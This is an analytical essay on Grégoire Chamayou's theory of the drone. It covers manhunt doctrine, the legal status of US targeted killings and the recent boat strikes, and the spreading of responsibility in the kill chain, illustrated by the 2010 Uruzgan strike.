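# Grégoire Chamayou on accountability, law and the democratic politics of drone war

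## What was Chamayou arguing against, and how did the argument develop?

Grégoire Chamayou is a French philosopher at the Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique, France's national research body. He is best known for *Théorie du drone*, which the Paris publisher La Fabrique released in 2013. Janet Lloyd's English translation followed in 2015, as *A Theory of the Drone* in the United States and *Drone Theory* in Britain. The book is about armed drones, which are aircraft that carry weapons but no crew. In Chamayou's main cases, a crew flies them from a base thousands of kilometres away. He argues against the United States' use of these aircraft after 2001 for targeted killing, in which a state plans and carries out the killing of a selected person who is not in its custody.

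Chamayou wrote about the history of medicine before he wrote about drones. Aarons (2013), in *Cartographies of Capture*, identifies the violent capture of bodies as the one theme running through his work and traces it to his 2008 book on human experiments in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Doctors of that period experimented on prisoners, orphans, slaves and the poor, and Chamayou asked how societies chose who would bear the risks of research on everyone else's behalf.

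*Les chasses à l'homme* (2010), translated as *Manhunts* in 2012, widened the question to the hunting of human beings, from the helots of Sparta to undocumented migrants. Two of its ideas return in the work on drones. The first is Chamayou's argument that every manhunt comes with a theory of its prey, which separates the people who deserve protection from those whom others may pursue. The second is that the hunter seldom faces the prey in person. Hegel's master wins that position by risking death in a fight between equals, whereas Chamayou's hunter sends dogs or hired men and risks very little. In *Predatory Power*, a 2011 review, Berard admired the book but thought it used "manhunt" too loosely, sometimes for one police method among several and sometimes for capitalist exploitation as a whole.

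The later work is less open to that complaint, because American officials had used the word "manhunt" themselves. George W. Bush spoke of a war that required "an international manhunt", and in 2002 his defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, asked how to organise the Pentagon for manhunts. Shortly after American commandos killed Osama bin Laden, Chamayou collected such statements in *The manhunt doctrine* (2011) and argued that a cowboy slogan had become policy. A footnote in the article announced a book on the drone.

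### The American strikes

The armed drone was new when Bush took office. In 1999 the Predator had flown over Kosovo as a surveillance aircraft, filming targets and marking them with lasers for piloted jets to bomb. *Hunting Humans by Remote Control*, an extract from the 2015 translation of Chamayou's book, dates its change into a weapon to 16 February 2001, when a Predator hit a target with a Hellfire antitank missile in a test in Nevada. By the end of that year, Predators were firing at people in Afghanistan.

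Both the armed forces and the CIA, a civilian intelligence agency, flew drones. The French edition distinguishes between their use in armed conflicts, as in Afghanistan, and in countries officially at peace: Somalia, Yemen and above all Pakistan, where the CIA ran the campaign. *An Ideology of the Drone* (Jeangène Vilmer 2014), the most detailed hostile review, also attributes strikes in Yemen and Somalia to the CIA.

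Chamayou concedes that exact numbers are hard to find. For Pakistan, the French edition gives a range of 2,640 to 3,474 people killed between 2004 and 2012. It puts the pace at one strike every four days, which English PEN, the writers' organisation, gives as the figure for 2011. Jeangène Vilmer gives yearly counts of 122 strikes in 2010, 73 in 2011, 48 in 2012 and 24 in part of 2013. That is one strike every three days in 2010 and one every five in 2011, so "every four days" is a fair average for the two years but somewhat high for 2011 alone. The campaign in Pakistan was already shrinking when the book came out.

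In *A Theory of the Drone*, Chamayou (2015) relies on a *New York Times* account to describe how a person became a target. Every week or so, more than a hundred security officials met by secure video link, went through the biographies of terrorism suspects and recommended names to the president, who approved each one orally. People in Washington called the day "Terror Tuesday". The administration did not disclose its criteria for putting someone on the list.

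That procedure covered people whose names the government knew. In a signature strike, the government did not know the targets' names and fired because their behaviour matched a pattern it linked to militants. Analysts looked for such matches by mapping a person's movements, contacts and habits over time, a method called pattern-of-life analysis. Jeangène Vilmer, who defends drones in general, cites a March 2010 strike on a man who had twice met other men in his car and had changed cars three times. Chamayou wrote that most strikes appeared to be signature strikes. If so, the weekly meeting, which drew most of the press attention, governed only a minority of strikes.

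### From the duel to the hunt

Chamayou calls this way of using force the militarised manhunt, or "cynegetic war", from the Greek for hunting. He contrasts it with war as the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz described it, a duel on a larger scale. In a duel, each side wants to beat the other and has to turn up and fight to do so.

Chamayou's description of how a hunt differs from battle comes from American officers. In 2005 three majors, Steven Marks, Thomas Meer and Matthew Nilson, wrote a thesis on manhunting at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university. Chamayou quotes its central observation that in battle "both combatants must confront to win", whereas in a manhunt the pursuer must confront and the fugitive must evade. The fugitive can win by staying free, without defeating anyone. (The 2011 essay credits the passage correctly, but the 2015 translation attributes it to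 a later writer, George Crawford.)

Most of the rest follows from that difference in aims. If the enemy will not come out to fight, mass and firepower matter less and the hard part is finding one person. The officers' stock example is General John Pershing, who led a large force into Mexico in 1916 after the revolutionary Pancho Villa and failed to catch him. Their alternative was a small team that tracks the fugitive through his relatives, friends and contacts. Crawford, a retired Air Force intelligence officer, summarised and extended the thesis in a 2009 monograph for the Joint Special Operations University. He describes the cycle special forces used: find the target, fix the location, finish the job, exploit whatever turns up there and analyse it for new leads, so that one raid can lead to several more. In Chamayou's reading, this approach treats the enemy as a node in a social network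 rather than a soldier in a chain of command, and planners hope to wreck the network by removing the right nodes.

Borders also mean something different in a manhunt. An army at war with a state crosses that state's border in order to fight it. A fugitive in a third country is sheltered by the border, because the pursuer has no authority on the other side, so the 2005 thesis counted sovereign borders among a fugitive's greatest allies. Chamayou concludes that a state which hunts will want a right of pursuit, where older empires claimed a right of conquest, and that the battlefield will then move with the hunted person. He compares this right to a rule of English common law that let people chase badgers and foxes over a neighbour's land because killing them was held to benefit the public.

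Crawford saw the same difficulty from the hunter's side. Soldiers who cross a border to seize or kill a terrorist might start a conflict between two countries, so he suggested leaving the work to intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. He saw "legal and moral advantage in ambiguity and plausible denial", a remark that strongly supports Chamayou's case.

The hunt is also preventive. Crawford wanted to break up networks "before they can harm innocents", and Chamayou objects that this bases an irreversible act on a person's estimated dangerousness rather than on anything the person has done. The hunt protects the hunter as well, a role the drone takes over from the pack of dogs, and the drone's crew cannot die in the encounter. This removes reciprocity, the condition that each side in a war can kill and be killed by the other. Chamayou traces all the confusions the drone causes in law and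 ethics to that loss.

The military studies support the account of pursuit, and the trouble with borders, almost word for word. They are weaker evidence that a "state doctrine" existed. Crawford was making a proposal, and complained in 2009 that the United States had no manhunting doctrine and that the Defense Department had not even published a definition of the term. His own definition ranges from finding and influencing a person to capturing and, "when necessary", killing them, and he thought the possibility of non-lethal methods was perhaps the most important lesson of the historical cases. In the thesis, too, the fugitive is trying to avoid capture. Chamayou says that in practice capture meant physical elimination. That may be a fair description of the drone campaign, since a drone cannot take prisoners, but it comes from the record of the strikes, not from the manuals.

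### Two sets of rules for killing

The legal quarrel over these strikes turns on two bodies of law that give different answers about the same person.

The law of armed conflict, which applies in war, allows one side to kill the other's fighters without warning but protects civilians from deliberate attack. A commander may, for instance, bomb a barracks at night while enemy soldiers are asleep inside, without first offering them a chance to surrender, but may not target the families across the road.

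Peacetime law allows the state to kill only as a last resort against a serious and immediate threat to life, a rule referred to here as the law-enforcement standard. A police marksman may shoot a hostage-taker who is about to kill a hostage, if nothing milder will save the hostage. If the hostage-taker escapes and the police find him asleep the next day, they have to arrest him.

Bin Laden's death shows why it matters whether a killing is judged as policing or as war. Chamayou considered Barack Obama's announcement that "justice has been done" an abuse of language, because justice involves courts and arrests, and police may not kill an unarmed suspect on sight. A lawyer who regarded bin Laden as the commander of an enemy force in an ongoing war would instead ask whether he was trying to surrender. A state conducting a manhunt combines the two approaches, selecting individuals for what they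 are suspected of, as the police do, while claiming an army's permission to kill them.

### The case for drones, and Chamayou's quarrel with it

In *A Theory of the Drone*, a review for Bard College's drone research centre, Hadfield quotes Chamayou calling his book "openly polemical" and explaining that he meant it to supply "discursive weapons" to people who oppose the policy. Chamayou was provoked by a group of philosophers who, as he saw it, lent the language of ethics to the military. He called their work "necro-ethics", a doctrine of killing well.

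Chamayou took his method from the French philosopher Simone Weil, who in the 1930s advised students of war to examine the means that armies use before the ends they pursue. On this view, a weapon shapes what its owners do with it. Jeangène Vilmer thinks the method misled Chamayou. States can carry out targeted killings with commandos, snipers, missiles or poison, and they fly drones mostly for surveillance. A book about one American policy should therefore not be called a theory of the drone, any more than a book about Russian cyber attacks should be called a theory of the computer. This is a fair objection to the title. It also means that Chamayou has to show, for each harm he describes, that it comes from the absence of risk to the crew and would not have come just as surely from a cruise missile.

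The philosopher Chamayou most wanted to answer was Bradley Strawser, who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, where the three majors had written their thesis. In "Moral Predators" (2010), Strawser argued that states have a duty to use drones. His argument rests on what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk: whoever orders a justified military action may not expose subordinates to a risk of death that does nothing to help the action succeed. If a drone can do the job as well as a piloted aircraft, the danger to the pilot is unnecessary, so the commander must send the drone. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) also quotes his view that drones merely extend a long history of moving the warrior further from the foe.

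Strawser's argument depends on its opening supposition, which he did not always keep in view. In 2012 he told the *Guardian* that drones were "all upside". Foreign Policy Association's *The Morality and Effectiveness of US Drone Policy* records the remark and the criticism it brought him. Four days later he published a clarification in the same newspaper. The passage reproduced in First Things' *Drone Use Is (or at least can be) Moral* is hedged throughout. It says that drones can be preferable if they discriminate better than other weapons, and that the duty to protect one's own side arises if the action is morally justified. Chamayou had accused such philosophers of believing in weapons that are "ethical in themselves". That phrase does not fit Strawser's considered position, though it does fit a British report Chamayou also quotes, which called unmanned aircraft "in itself morally justified"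 because they save aircrew.

Chamayou still disagrees with Strawser on two points. First, he accepts that armies have always sought to strike from further away, but points out that a longer-range gun increases the distance between weapon and target, whereas a drone puts thousands of kilometres between the operator and the weapon. This eliminates the operator's risk in combat instead of just reducing it, and he thinks that makes drone warfare a different kind of activity. Second, Strawser assumes a commander who has already decided to act and is choosing the equipment. Chamayou suspects that the equipment affects the decision, because a leader who will lose nobody has less reason to hold back. Strawser's principle could be sound without addressing this effect.

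The book then makes four claims. First, drone strikes blur the line between war and policing by combining war's licence to kill with policing's focus on individual suspects. Second, the kill chain, the sequence of people, procedures and machines that finds a target, approves the strike and carries it out, spreads responsibility so widely that nobody answers for a death. Third, governments that can fight without risking their citizens' lives no longer depend on those citizens' consent. Chamayou calls the result democratic militarism, a democracy's readiness to wage wars whose casualties are not its own people. Fourth, a state that uses drones to watch and kill people abroad can also use them against its own population.

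## Do drone strikes belong to war, to policing or to neither?

Chamayou makes two independent arguments that drones blur war and policing. One is about where a war takes place, and the other is about why soldiers may kill at all. The argument about place is much stronger.

### A battlefield the size of a body

In *The Kill Box*, Chamayou (2015) develops the idea that the battlefield in a manhunt is a small zone of hostility that moves with the hunted person.

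The chapter takes its title from the kill box, a method of military planning that dates from the early 1990s. A kill box is a block of space that planners mark on a map and commanders can open, activate, freeze and close. Once it is set up, aircraft can attack targets on the ground inside it without consulting the commanders again. In 2005 the president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, recommended the system to Rumsfeld for fighting insurgents, because commanders could size the boxes for open country or for a city and open and close them quickly.

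Chamayou concludes that inside a kill box "one may fire at will". The military definition he quotes lets a pilot fire without further coordination with a commander, but it doesn't let the pilot shoot anyone. Chamayou himself describes a patchwork in which each square has its own rules of engagement. The kill box is more useful to him as a model of a war zone that is small, temporary and movable. Its design doesn't tie it to a declared war, so in principle an officer could open one wherever a wanted person turned up. Chamayou suggests that with miniature drones it could shrink to a single room.

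The battlefield therefore shrinks to the target's body and, because the body moves, expands to the whole world. Chamayou thinks the drone's precision drives both changes, because the more exactly a crew can hit one person, the more easily officials can argue that they may do so outside any war zone. Some American lawyers argued that, legally, a conflict goes where its participants go. They warned that fixed boundaries would give terrorists a sanctuary in every country with weak policing. In 2010, Human Rights Watch asked Obama how far this argument went, and whether it would allow the United States to kill a suspect in a Paris apartment or at a bus station in Iowa City.

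Chamayou argues that if a government may kill its enemies outside war zones, its power to kill them has no limit. In a line quoted in *The Drone Penal Colony* (Wills 2018), he says such a government is "claiming the equivalent of a right to extrajudicial execution". If being in a war zone no longer matters, a person becomes a lawful target solely because the government has decided he is an enemy. He cannot contest that decision, and no court reviews it before the strike.

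The lawyer Kenneth Anderson, who supports drone strikes, agrees that they upset an old assumption about where war takes place. In *Targeted Killing and Drone Warfare*, Anderson (2011) explains that the laws of war never needed explicit geographical boundaries, because the weapons of the time made it obvious where the fighting was. He also sets out the American reply that in the Second World War, too, the conflict went where the fighters went. On this view, if an enemy could leave the war by crossing a border or lying low for a month, he could stop and restart it whenever it suited him. This reply deals well with fighters who move, but it assumes that there is a war and that the man targeted is one of its fighters. Legal critics challenge these assumptions.

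### The legal dilemma

In *Teoría del dron* (2016), the Spanish edition of his book, Chamayou asks which body of law the United States was relying on for its drone strikes. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, avoided choosing in a March 2010 speech. He defended the strikes as lawful either in an armed conflict or in self-defence, without explaining which justification applied to which strikes. Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, objected that these were two radically different sets of rules.

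If the strikes are policing, the law-enforcement standard applies. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of international law, points out that this standard requires officers to be able to give a warning before they shoot to kill, which a drone crew cannot do. Some defenders compare the drone to a police officer's bulletproof vest, since both protect the person who uses force. Chamayou replies that an officer in a vest can still take prisoners. After a drone strike, a government can always report that capture was impossible, but it ruled out capture by choosing the drone.

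The strikes can be acts of war only if there is an armed conflict. O'Connell argued that there was none in Pakistan, because organised armed groups were not fighting each other intensely there, and that without one nobody may use battlefield weapons. Her case study covered 2004 to 2009, and her claim is hard to accept for the end of that period. According to Jeangène Vilmer, the Pakistani air force dropped 10,600 bombs on the north-western tribal areas between late 2008 and late 2010, and one army offensive in 2009 killed nearly 2,000 people. That looks like an armed conflict on any ordinary test. But it was Pakistan's own conflict with the Pakistani Taliban, so an American strike could count as part of it only if the United States was fighting in it too. Lawyers would have to apply the same tests to Yemen and Somalia.

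The CIA's drone crews are civilians, who lack a soldier's immunity even in a genuine war, and the country where they kill someone could prosecute them for murder. Chamayou also calls their participation a war crime, but the passage he quotes supports only the murder charge.

Anderson identifies a difficulty specific to classifying targeted killing as war. An armed conflict with a non-state group exists only if the violence is sustained, intense, systematic and organised. The precision that defenders admire in drones keeps violence to a minimum when a strike goes to plan, so no single strike comes near that threshold. The government therefore had to add up its strikes across several countries and many years and call the total one war with al-Qaeda. Chamayou quotes Anderson conceding that an armed conflict needs a place, however loosely defined, and that this place cannot be the entire planet.

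Anderson rejects the choice between war and policing. Koh's speech pointed to a third possibility that Anderson calls "naked" self-defence, where a state uses force against a terrorist group abroad without being in an armed conflict with it. Abraham Sofaer, one of Koh's predecessors, had claimed in 1989 that the United States could strike terrorists in any country that was unable or unwilling to control them. On this view, a state can strike without already being at war or first attempting an arrest.

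Chamayou objects that this hybrid combines the permissions of both bodies of law without the obligations of either. He also objects that Anderson bases it on what American officials have said and done, which makes the killings lawful because the government that carries them out says they are. He calls the result a licence to kill, a phrase he borrows from Alston.

The objection is partly unfair. Anderson uses "naked" to mean self-defence without a surrounding armed conflict, whereas Chamayou takes it to mean self-defence free of the usual legal restraints. Anderson says that a state acting in self-defence must still meet the standards of necessity, proportionality and distinction (telling fighters from civilians). But distinction is hard to apply outside an armed conflict. A person normally counts as a fighter because he belongs to, or fights for, one side. Without sides, the government has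 only its own estimate of who is dangerous.

### Does the right to kill depend on mutual risk?

Chamayou's second argument would apply even if every strike took place in a recognised war. A soldier who kills an enemy soldier within the rules commits no crime. Chamayou takes his explanation for this from Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist who compared war to a duel. By entering the fight, each side tacitly gives the other permission to kill in return for the same permission.

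Chamayou adds his own premise that a permission is worth something only to people who can use it. A man under a Predator in Pakistan cannot kill the crew in Nevada. His side has given a permission the other side can use in exchange for one it cannot, so the bargain no longer holds, and neither does the excuse for killing that depended on it. War then becomes "a putting-to-death", in the translation Wills quotes.

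This would be wrong as a description of current law. Artillery crews may shell soldiers whose guns cannot reach them, and pilots may bomb from above the range of any weapon on the ground. The law lets them attack enemy fighters because of those fighters' status, whatever danger they pose at that moment. Chamayou acknowledges that war is not a combat sport, that the two sides do not need equal weapons, and that the formal right to kill survives when only one side can exercise it. He calls the problem "metajuridical", meaning that it concerns the reason for the law rather than its content.

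The argument is weak even as an account of the reason. Pufendorf's pact is between the two sides in a war, and a side can remain at risk when one of its crews is not. Al-Qaeda and the Taliban could not reach the crews in Nevada, but they killed Americans elsewhere. Anderson points out that the strikes depended heavily on intelligence work on the ground, and militants could reach the people who did it.

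A more basic difficulty is that the United States never granted these enemies permission to kill its soldiers. The immunity Chamayou describes applies to wars between states. In a conflict between a state and an armed group, the state can try a captured fighter for murder even if he attacked only soldiers. The mutual right to kill that drones are supposed to have made meaningless was therefore already missing, even when American infantrymen shared every danger with the Taliban.

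Soldiers' immunity can also be explained in other ways. A soldier who faces a murder charge for any killing, however carefully he fights, has less reason to spare prisoners or civilians. Immunity for those who keep the rules gives both armies a reason to keep them, and this incentive applies at any distance. The only rival view Chamayou discusses at length is that of Strawser and the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who hold that a fighter's moral right to kill depends on having a just cause. Chamayou replies that both sides will claim the just cause, so the principle can't settle who has that right until one of them has won. This is a good reply, but a defender of drones does not have to hold the view it answers.

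Chamayou's historical support is mixed. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius reported that nations forbade poison, partly because the victim has no chance to defend himself, which makes poison look like a precedent for the drone. But Chamayou admits that princes really banned it because they were the most likely victims. He also cites the American philosopher Michael Walzer, who wrote during the Kosovo war that "you can't kill unless you are prepared to die". Walzer was objecting to NATO leaders who had ruled out ground troops in advance, and he accepted that soldiers may fire from a safe distance. Jeangène Vilmer notes that by 2013 Walzer thought drone strikes could be justified under tough constraints.

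Elliott Prasse-Freeman, reviewing the book in The New Inquiry (*Droning On*), finds the whole argument sentimental. He says Chamayou offers "a theory of the noble soldier" instead of a theory of the drone, complains mainly that killing from Nevada is unsporting, and neglects the people on the ground. This is a fair description of the parts about military courage, but it does not fit the legal chapter, because whether a killing is a crime matters a good deal to the victim's family.

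Prasse-Freeman also points out that Western armies have killed from a distance, at little risk to themselves, since the colonial wars. This point is harder to answer, and Chamayou's own examples support it. He cites the British army's killing of some ten thousand Sudanese in 1898 with the help of the new Maxim machine gun. If one-sidedness cancels the right to kill, it did so then too, and drones are a recent case of the same wrong.

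### The weapon or the policy?

Jeangène Vilmer's complaint that Chamayou confused the drone with one American policy for using it also applies to Chamayou's legal argument. Jeangène Vilmer argues that drones in Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Mali raised no legal problem that aircraft and helicopters did not. In Libya, French surveillance drones found fighters who were firing rockets into inhabited areas, and jets then attacked the fighters.

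The geographer Derek Gregory, who is more sympathetic to Chamayou, reports in Geographical Imaginations' *Ideology of the drone* (2013) that drones released only 5 to 6 per cent of the weapons the US Air Force used in Afghanistan between 2009 and 2011. Piloted aircraft did nearly all the bombing. Gregory adds that drones no doubt helped to find the targets for many of the piloted aircraft's strikes, so the figure understates their part in the killing.

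Chamayou anticipated some of this in his introduction. He writes that he takes most of his examples from the United States because the new weapon's use is clearest there, and that he is looking for tendencies, which need not produce the same result everywhere. His best example of how a weapon commits its owner is that a state relying on armed drones has ruled out capture.

The same is true of a fighter jet or a cruise missile. The drone differs in that it can watch one person for days and then fire, in a country where the government would not risk a pilot. This makes killings outside war zones easier but does not change their legal status. On this point, later events have supported Chamayou more than his critic Jeangène Vilmer expected. Jeangène Vilmer wrote in 2014 that owning armed Reapers had not led the British to adopt targeted killing. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan,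 a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, and the government defended the strike as self-defence.

### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they said was carrying drugs, and strikes have continued there and in the eastern Pacific. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, counted at least 81 destroyed vessels by 1 December 2026. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) separately counted at least 248 deaths after a further strike on 5 December.

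For years the US Coast Guard had stopped boats like these as a matter of law enforcement. Unlike Koh, who had kept his options open, the Trump administration classed its strikes as war. In a confidential notice to Congress obtained by The Intercept (2025), it declared a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organisations, and called three of the dead "unlawful combatants". Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general who runs a law centre at Duke University, told The Washington Times (2025) that the government was now working under a "law of war regime".

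Its lawyers have been less consistent about why the people on board are targets. The notice to Congress, as Just Security reads it, relies on their status as members of an armed group. A classified Justice Department opinion, which The Intercept described in November 2025, reportedly treats the drugs as the military target, because selling them raises money for the cartels. In a later memorandum on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the department counted civilians as taking part in hostilities if they assist "war-sustaining activities". Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* rejects that reading of the law. Such a rule would be very broad, since many people in any country do work that helps pay for a war.

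The critics' main objection is the one O'Connell made about Pakistan, and it is stronger here. Just Security argues that the strikes cannot even be war crimes, because there is no war. Against al-Qaeda, the United States could point to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the fighting in Afghanistan, and Anderson could write that all three branches of government accepted that a conflict existed. Trump declared this conflict without the consent of Congress. There is also little sign of combat. KSL's *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes* reports that American forces killed eleven people on three boats in one night and that, according to their commanders, no American was harmed. One-sidedness does matter in law here, because an armed conflict requires fighting between organised parties, and the smugglers do not appear to be fighting.

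Judged by the rules of policing, the strikes fail more plainly. Madison365 reports that American forces took the crews off five alleged refuelling boats before sinking the boats, so capture at sea is possible when commanders want it. In the first attack, American forces killed two men who had survived the initial strike. Some members of Congress who watched the video described the men as unarmed and waving from the wreckage. If that is right, killing them was unlawful in war and in peace. In June 2026, civil-rights groups were still asking a federal court to make the government release its legal opinion, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo* (2026).

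Chamayou had expected a new legal category to emerge between war and policing. Instead, the administration stretched the existing category of war to cover a crime. This confirms Gregory's warning, which Chamayou quotes in *The Kill Box*, that the reasoning used to extend the battlefield beyond Afghanistan can be extended indefinitely. It also supports Jeangène Vilmer's case, because the legal argument would be the same if every missile had come from a piloted aircraft.

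### Ukraine

Russian and Ukrainian drone strikes on each other's forces clearly belong to war, since any fighting between the armed forces of two states counts as an international armed conflict. They instead test whether drone warfare can be reciprocal. Both sides use armed drones in enormous numbers. Many are small and carry a single explosive charge, and their operators work close enough to the front for the other side to find and kill them, which both armies deliberately try to do.

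This refutes the broadest version of Chamayou's claim. He writes in his introduction that the armed drone makes it impossible, from the outset, for its user to die while killing. That was true of a crew in Nevada whose targets could not reach Nevada. The crew's safety depended on their distance from the aircraft and on the enemy's weakness, and neither is a property of drones in general. Chamayou can still claim that drones remove the risk to their crews when a powerful state uses them from far away against people who have nothing comparable.

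The war in Ukraine also does not fit the contrast between a duel and a hunt. A drone crew may chase a single soldier across a field, and the soldier succeeds if he gets away, as in the American manuals on manhunting. But the other army's crews are looking for the drone crew at the same time. Evidently, both sides can be at risk even when one is pursuing an individual. Pursuing an enemy soldier who has not surrendered and can still fight is ordinary, lawful war, but hunting a civilian is unlawful however much danger the operator is in.

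## Who answers for a death when many people and machines take part?

A court or inquiry can enforce the rules only against someone, whether a strike counts as war or policing. Chamayou's second claim is that the kill chain makes it hard to identify that person. He argues this in full only for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. His main complaint about remotely crewed drones is that the people in the chain do not know whom they are killing. The complaints are connected because it is hard to blame a person who acted in good faith on someone else's mistaken report.

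### From data to missile

The first step is collecting data, often before anyone has a target in mind. In what Chamayou calls activity-based intelligence, analysts record what people in a place are doing and look for suspicious activity. Older methods began with a suspect and tried to find him. In "Oceanic Enemy", a 2015 article on the history of the National Security Agency, America's electronic eavesdropping service, he traces this approach to the Cold War, when the US Navy used underwater microphones to pick out Soviet submarines by their acoustic "signature". After 2001, officials hoped to find terrorists in the same way, as faint signals amid noise. But militants in Pakistan drive, telephone and hold meetings much as their neighbours do, while hardly anything else in the sea sounds like a submarine.

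Pattern-of-life analysis comes next, and Chamayou compares its result to Facebook, Google Maps and an Outlook calendar laid over one another. His central objection is that a "quantity of indications cannot be converted into quality". A count of phone calls shows that two people are in touch, but not whether they are comrades, cousins or a candidate and a voter.

Zabet Amanullah died because of a mistake of this kind. On 2 September 2010 American authorities announced that they had killed an important Taliban leader in Afghanistan. They had actually killed Amanullah, a civilian taking part in an election campaign, and nine other people. Special forces troops told the journalist Kate Clark that they had been targeting telephones rather than tracking a name. More intercepted calls would not have shown who was holding the phone.

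On 17 March 2011, an American strike at Datta Khel in Pakistan hit a group of men because, officials said, they had acted like militants linked to al-Qaeda. The men were actually holding a jirga, a traditional assembly, to settle a local dispute. Chamayou gives an estimate of 19 to 30 civilians killed.

The objection is too strong as a general rule. Detectives and doctors also reason from accumulated clues, and several independent clues can come close to proof. But militants are rare, which can make even an accurate test unreliable. Suppose a region of 500,000 people contains 1,000 militants, and a test correctly flags 99 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 990 militants and 4,990 civilians, so about five out of every six people flagged will be innocent. Other evidence, such as an informant who knows the man, can reduce the error.

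The next steps are nomination and approval. When the president approved a named target, he relied on a biography that others had compiled. In a signature strike, officials approve a type of behaviour, and someone further down the chain judges whether the people on the screen are behaving that way.

The crew's view is a weak check on all this. A former CIA officer whom Chamayou quotes admitted that "you can only see so much from 20,000 feet", and in April 2011 American drones failed to distinguish two Marines in full battle gear from insurgents. The satellite link also delays the picture, so the crew aims at a scene that is already slightly out of date.

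### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Chamayou opens his book with extracts from a Predator crew's conversation before and after an attack in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The *Los Angeles Times* obtained the transcript through a freedom of information request, and Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published it in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*.

Before dawn, an American special forces team and Afghan troops landed at the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. They overheard Taliban radio messages calling fighters together, and the crew of a piloted gunship saw vehicles driving towards the village. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) shows how quickly the team made up its mind about the vehicles. Its air controller, who directed the aircraft for the ground commander, called them "bad" and said the team would have to "work on trying to get enough to engage".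 Under the rules of engagement he needed evidence of hostile intent, which in practice meant weapons and men of fighting age.

The gunship crew could not confirm any weapons. The controller had been arranging non-lethal fire in front of the vehicles to stop them, but he wanted to destroy them, so he put this on hold and sent for a Predator, which had a better camera.

From then on, information reached the ground commander, an Army captain, through several people. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the Predator's video and typed their observations to the crew in Nevada. The pilot radioed the information to the controller, who told the captain. The chief screener worked for a private company and had no direct contact with the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011).

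At 5:37 the screeners reported at least one child beside a vehicle. The Predator's camera operator swore and doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. He then told the controller that there were two "possible" children. Two hours later the controller asked whether they were teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed about twelve, the pilot said early teens, and the screeners agreed on "adolescents". The controller replied that a twelve-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The chief screener later told investigators that the children had looked between seven and thirteen.

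Derek Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations, reconstructs from the investigation file what happened when the vehicles turned west, away from the troops. The screeners wrote that the vehicles appeared to be leaving and were too far away to be outflanking anyone. The crew's intelligence coordinator replied that jets overhead had spooked them, and the pilot never told the controller what the screeners thought. The captain, hearing more reports of fighters gathering, decided that the vehicles were completing a ring around him.

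The captain's headquarters in Kandahar might have corrected him. The night duty officer, three weeks into the job, had watched for hours without waking a superior. The day shift called a military lawyer, who saw no hostile act or intent and advised against an air strike. The officers agreed to have helicopters stop and search the vehicles, but nobody told the captain in time. Meanwhile a colonel at Bagram, one level further up, had not looked at a map and was pressing for a strike because he thought the vehicles were still approaching.

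The helicopter crews who fired could not see the Predator's video. The captain had requested aircraft as a precaution, but by the time his request reached the crews it had become a call for help from troops under attack. The crews set off expecting 35 to 50 Taliban with heavy weapons on their trucks. At about 8:45 they destroyed all three vehicles, which were by then roughly 15 kilometres from the troops, nearly three times as far away as at the start. Village elders named 23 dead, while the American investigators counted 15 or 16. The passengers were unarmed Hazaras, members of an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together for safety.

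Everyone involved had relied on someone else. The captain relied on the pilot's reports, while the pilot regarded the legal judgement as the captain's problem. The chief screener said it was not her job to second-guess commanders.

Major General Timothy McHale led the investigation, which produced a file of about 2,000 pages. He mainly criticised the Predator crew for reporting inaccurately and ignoring or playing down signs that the convoy was harmless, and the command posts for failing to analyse the situation, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, some of them senior, and admonished two junior ones. A reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*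 (2010). McChrystal also asked the Air Force to investigate the crew. But the penalties were administrative and punished officers for doing their jobs badly. McHale found no breach of the laws of war, and nobody was held responsible for an unlawful killing.

Holder finds that the crew kept asking whether a strike would satisfy the rules instead of asking who was in the vehicles. Holder does not think they knew the passengers were civilians and lied about it. Chamayou makes a similar point about rules when he writes that modern atrocities mostly happen within the law, through the way officials specify its terms. Holder warns, however, that there is no comparable record of another drone operation with which to compare the finding about the crew.

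Uruzgan is an awkward opening for a book about drones, because piloted helicopters did the killing. But the Predator still mattered a great deal, because without it the controller would probably have gone ahead with the non-lethal fire.

### Who has been held responsible?

Armies divided the work of killing long before they had drones. In September 2009 a German colonel at Kunduz ordered piloted American jets to bomb two hijacked fuel tankers, and the bombs killed dozens of civilians. He had secured the air support by reporting that troops were in contact with the enemy, but he had no forces in the immediate area, according to Geographical Imaginations. German prosecutors dropped the case against him.

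Drones do involve more people. The Air Force needed about 168 people to keep one Predator flying for 24 hours, against fewer than 100 for an F-16 mission. But many of these people maintain the aircraft and have no say over targets. The Los Angeles Times reported that an Air Force pilot commanded every flight and was formally responsible for any attack, and that someone in uniform had to review any contractor analysis used in targeting.

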